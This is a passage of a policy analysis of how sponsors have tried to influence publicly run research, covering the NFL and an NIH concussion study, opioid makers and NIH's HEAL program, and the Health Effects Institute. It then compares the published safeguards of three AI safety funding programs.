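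The NFL described its gift to NIH as unrestricted, and its agreements with NIH left the agency to review proposals and choose the winners. NIH's policy manual also barred donors from taking part in peer review or otherwise influencing grant decisions. But the league had two seats on a board that helped set research priorities, according to the Los Angeles Times column *How the NFL tried to manipulate a government study on football* (2016). It also paid in instalments, and the league, NIH and the foundation had to approve a research plan before each one.

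In July 2014, the NFL's general counsel signed a plan for a study of chronic traumatic encephalopathy (CTE) and committed $16,325,242, nearly the whole cost. In May 2015, NIH gave the highest ranking to a proposal led by Robert Stern of Boston University, who had criticised the league and backed players who opposed its concussion settlement.

The league's medical staff then tried to change the decision, according to an ESPN report carried by ABC7 News. In June 2015, the league's medical director emailed the foundation to question whether the Boston group could be unbiased and to ask it to slow the process. The league's chief health adviser sent NIH a 61-page affidavit that Stern had filed in the players' case. Richard Ellenbogen, co-chair of the league's committee on brain injuries, joined a call with NIH about the league's objections, although he had been part of a competing application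 for the same grant.

The league also complained that one of the reviewers had written a paper with a colleague of Stern's. That could be a conflict of interest, and a donor who notices one should be able to report it. NIH looked into the complaint and found it baseless.

NIH kept Stern and decided in September to pay for the whole study itself if necessary. The foundation's director asked the league to cover at least the first year, saying this would "help dampen criticism". In December the league offered $2 million, which NIH refused. Collins also rejected an earlier suggestion from another member of the league's brain-injury committee to spend the $16 million on a project that would involve the league's own advisers and skip NIH's peer review.

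When ESPN reported in December 2015 that the league had backed out, NIH and the foundation had known about the pressure for about six months. Democratic staff on the House Energy and Commerce Committee then investigated and concluded that the league had acted improperly and that NIH had protected its review, but that the foundation had failed as an intermediary (*Democratic Committee Investigation Finds NFL Improperly Attempted to Influence NIH*, 2016). Walter Koroshetz, who ran the NIH institute concerned, told the staff he knew of no other donor that had tried to intervene in NIH's selection of grants.

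The league rejected the allegations. In NFL's *House Report*, a league spokesman said that the league had raised concerns about the nature of the study and possible conflicts of interest through the appropriate channels, and that NIH and the foundation had made the final funding decision. He objected that the investigators had accused the league's doctors without speaking to them. He also pointed out that $12 million of the gift had already gone to brain research, including studies of CTE, so the league had not simply avoided the subject.

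House Republicans partly took the league's side. *GOP seeks review of claims NFL tried to sway concussion study* (Fainaru-Wada and Fainaru, 2016) reports that they asked for an independent review and suggested that NIH had encouraged the league by continuing to discuss its objections. They had a point, since the foundation arranged a conference call when it could have reminded the league of the rules. But this doesn't explain why the league let Ellenbogen, a losing applicant, speak for it. He denied trying to influence NIH.

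The Democrats recommended that the foundation give donors the exact wording of NIH's policy at the start, and that it and NIH agree on a procedure for handling improper pressure. The partnership ended in August 2017 with more than half the money unspent, according to KALW (2017). NIH said it would welcome a simple donation to its gift fund instead. The NFL says it gave $7.65 million each to a military study of concussion and an NIH-funded study of head injuries, and $2.25 million to NIH's institute on aging.

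The league therefore still spent the money on neuroscience, but chose the recipients itself. NIH had to find about $16 million it hadn't planned to spend, and the foundation's director had warned the league that this would prevent NIH from funding other good research for several years. The selection rule stopped the league from removing Stern but didn't require it to fund him.

### Drug companies and the opioid program

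In May 2017, NIH announced a partnership to develop treatments for opioid addiction and less addictive painkillers. The partnership would be worth about $400 million, and NIH director Francis Collins hoped drug companies would pay half, according to KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Were Set To Team Up With NIH On Massive Opioid Study*. Several drug companies faced lawsuits over their part in the opioid crisis.

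NIH had no specific rule about donors with a stake in the result until its outside advisers proposed one in spring 2018. They recommended that NIH take no money for opioid research from companies involved in the relevant lawsuits, and give those companies no part in governing any partnership. CrossFit, a fitness company that campaigns against industry influence on health research, quotes both recommendations in *NIH Maintains Murky Opioid Partnerships Despite Law, Policy, and Scandals* (2019).

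Collins first replied that the crisis was too big for any one organisation and that drug companies should contribute, according to BioCentury's *Collins responds to criticism of HEAL Initiative*. But later in April, NIH announced that its new opioid program, HEAL, would decline the companies' money, according to FDAnews' *NIH’s HEAL Initiative Reverses Course and Will Refuse Private Funding*. NIH acknowledged that involving companies being sued could damage trust in the research. The *New York Times* had published its exposé of the alcohol trial only a month earlier, which probably made the advice harder to ignore.

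The advisers raised the problem before money changed hands, so nobody had to uncover any misconduct. But in 2019 CrossFit reported that employees of Pfizer and of a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary sat on a committee that informed HEAL's governance, although both companies were involved in opioid lawsuits. A seat on such a committee is much less than control, but it is hard to reconcile with the advisers' second recommendation.

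NIH gave up as much as $200 million in expected contributions for a rule that outsiders could easily check, because lawsuits are public, unlike most conversations about trial design. An AI safety funder could adopt a narrower rule, refusing a company's money for tests of that company's own models but accepting it for other work. The funder would still need the company's help with access, just as NIH still wanted drug companies' expertise.

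### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute balances industry money with public money. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry normally each pay half of its core budget. The two funders often have opposite interests in a result, because vehicle makers would benefit from evidence that exhaust fumes are fairly harmless, while the EPA has to defend the limits it sets.

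Neither funder runs the institute, a non-profit with an independent board. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. A research committee of outside scientists chooses and oversees the studies. Because scientists who have picked a project and followed it for years may want it to succeed, a review committee that has no part in choosing or overseeing studies assesses the finished work. The institute publishes this assessment with the results.

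The best-known test of this design involved the Six Cities study. Harvard researchers followed adults in six American cities and reported in 1993 that death rates were higher where the air contained more fine particles. The EPA relied partly on this evidence when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality.

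Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa checked the data, reproduced the original results and tested other possible explanations. Its 2000 report upheld the link between fine particles and mortality, and found it was stronger among people with less education. Nobody exposed a breach of the rules. After the reanalysis, the study's critics could no longer object that only its authors had seen the data.

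The vehicle industry did not welcome the finding but continued to fund the institute. Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that a sponsor with a stake in the result will keep paying after a finding that could cost it money. But vehicles are only one source of fine particles, so the industry had less to lose than a company would if researchers found a dangerous fault in its only product.

The design also depends on the funders having different interests. The British government and the AI companies in the Alignment Project both want people to adopt AI, so splitting the funding equally between them would balance their influence less well than it does for the EPA and the vehicle makers.

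Public money can also bring political pressure. In May 2026, the White House budget office proposed new rules for all federal grants. The rules would give political leaders the final say over NIH's discretionary awards, according to a letter from House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, who oppose the change. The EPA pays its half of the institute's budget through federal awards, so the proposed rules could affect that money too. The institute's committees could still choose studies on merit, but they don't control whether the government renews its share.

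### How NIH tightened its rules on gifts

After the alcohol trial, NIH promised to evaluate all private donations to its research projects, according to KFF Health News' *Rocked By Alcohol-Industry Ethics Scandal, NIH To Evaluate All Private Donations* (2018). NIH's December 2018 report set out changes to the stage before a call for proposals, when most of the damage in the alcohol trial had occurred.

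Officials who want the foundation's help must now describe their earlier contacts with each possible partner. On a form, they answer yes, no or unsure to whether staff have exchanged emails or calls, met in person, or discussed scientific goals, unpublished data or funding. NIH and a joint NIH-foundation committee then assess the proposal against ten criteria, including conflicts of interest and whether the budget clearly shows who pays for what.

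NIH decided that it must make the final decisions on a trial's design and data analysis. Outside scientists should not help write funding calls, even if they attended a workshop on the subject. NIH should discuss the idea for every call in an open session and publish at least the list of participants, the slides and a summary from any workshop that informs a call.

NIH also planned to keep a central record of partnerships that its institutes turn down for non-scientific reasons, such as the partner's reputation. Without that record, a company that one institute had rejected could try another of the 27.

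The new form still relies on officials to report their own contacts honestly, and in the alcohol trial officials had hidden theirs. The form would have made hiding them riskier, because an official would have had to give a false answer in writing, but it wouldn't have revealed the meetings. The director's signature confirms only that staff followed the right procedures "to the extent possible".

Universities can also overlook donations that should be reported. Researchers must tell NIH about a donation if it counts as support for their research, but not if it counts as a gift. The health department's inspector general found that most institutions didn't fully understand the difference, according to *Most Institutions That Received NIH Funding Did Not Fully Understand* (2025). A company could therefore support a grant-holder directly without NIH learning of it, even if nobody meant to hide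 the money.

### How the failures came to light

Journalists exposed both the alcohol trial and the football league's campaign, although some officials already knew about each. Exposure took about six months for the league and almost five years for the alcohol companies. The league's campaign probably came out sooner because the league was trying to overturn a decision that NIH wanted to keep, which gave NIH a reason to resist and to keep records. In the alcohol trial, the officials, researchers and companies all wanted the same thing, so none of them had a reason to complain.

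An intermediary can keep a sponsor away from officials, but it can also hide what the sponsor asks for. Reporters could request the alcohol emails because federal employees had taken part in them. If the companies had negotiated only with the foundation, as the rules intended, reporters might never have seen those conversations, because such foundations are mostly exempt from public records laws.

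Disclosing the funding alone would not have been enough. The foundation's website named the five alcohol companies as donors, but the public registry of clinical trials listed only NIAAA as the sponsor, so a doctor who looked up the trial there would have had no reason to suspect the industry's involvement. Even if she had found the donor list, she would not have learned about the meetings from it.

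### Which safeguards the AI programs had

The table shows whether the public documents of three AI programs include the rules that mattered in these cases. The documents are mainly NSF's calls and the UK AI Security Institute's guidance for applicants. "Not stated" means the documents don't mention a safeguard, though the partners may have agreed on one privately.

| Safeguard | NSF and Amazon | NSF, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures | Alignment Project |
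|---|---|---|---|
| Record of officials' talks with sponsors before the call | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| People who help write the call can't apply | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Host alone chooses the projects | Yes | Yes | No; funders may add their own scores |
| Sponsors can't read proposals | Yes | No | No |
| Sponsors' staff can't join proposals | Not stated in 2019; limits in 2021 | Yes | Not stated |
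| Host checks reviewers for conflicts of interest | Yes | Yes | Yes, but details not stated |
| Sponsor must pay for any project the host picks | Not stated | Not needed; NSF pays every grant | Not stated |
| Sponsor can't direct the research | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Researchers can publish unwelcome results | Yes, after any patent filing | Not stated | Depends on the funder |
| Separate committee reviews the finished work | Not stated | Not stated | No; the project's own team reviews final reports |
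| Procedure for improper pressure from a sponsor | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

NSF's rules for Amazon were the strictest on the choice of projects, which is also where NIH's rules held up against the football league. But none of the three programs published a safeguard against what went wrong in the alcohol trial, where officials and sponsors planned the research together before other applicants had heard of it. There is no sign that this happened in the AI programs, though the public documents wouldn't show it if it had.

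Amazon could in principle have withheld its money, as the football league did, by refusing to sign its agreement with a university. The call didn't cover that case. But even for the largest possible grant in 2019, NSF would have had to find only $625,000 to replace Amazon's half, compared with the $16 million that NIH had to find for Stern's study.

A company in the Alignment Project could avoid funding a critic without breaking any rule, by giving a low score to a team that planned to test its models and leaving another partner to pay. That is more honest than promising an unrestricted gift and then withdrawing it, and a good project might well find another funder. But the football league's campaign became a scandal because it violated a published rule. If a partner in the Alignment Project turned down a critic, outsiders would probably never hear about it and would have no rule to hold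 the partner to.

The football case is also a reason to be careful with the "yes" entries in the table. The league called its gift "unrestricted" in its press release, but the agreements behind the gift gave the league a say over each research plan and let it pay in instalments. NSF and the AI Security Institute have published their rules for applicants, but not their agreements with the sponsors. Those agreements would show when each sponsor had to pay and on what grounds it could stop.
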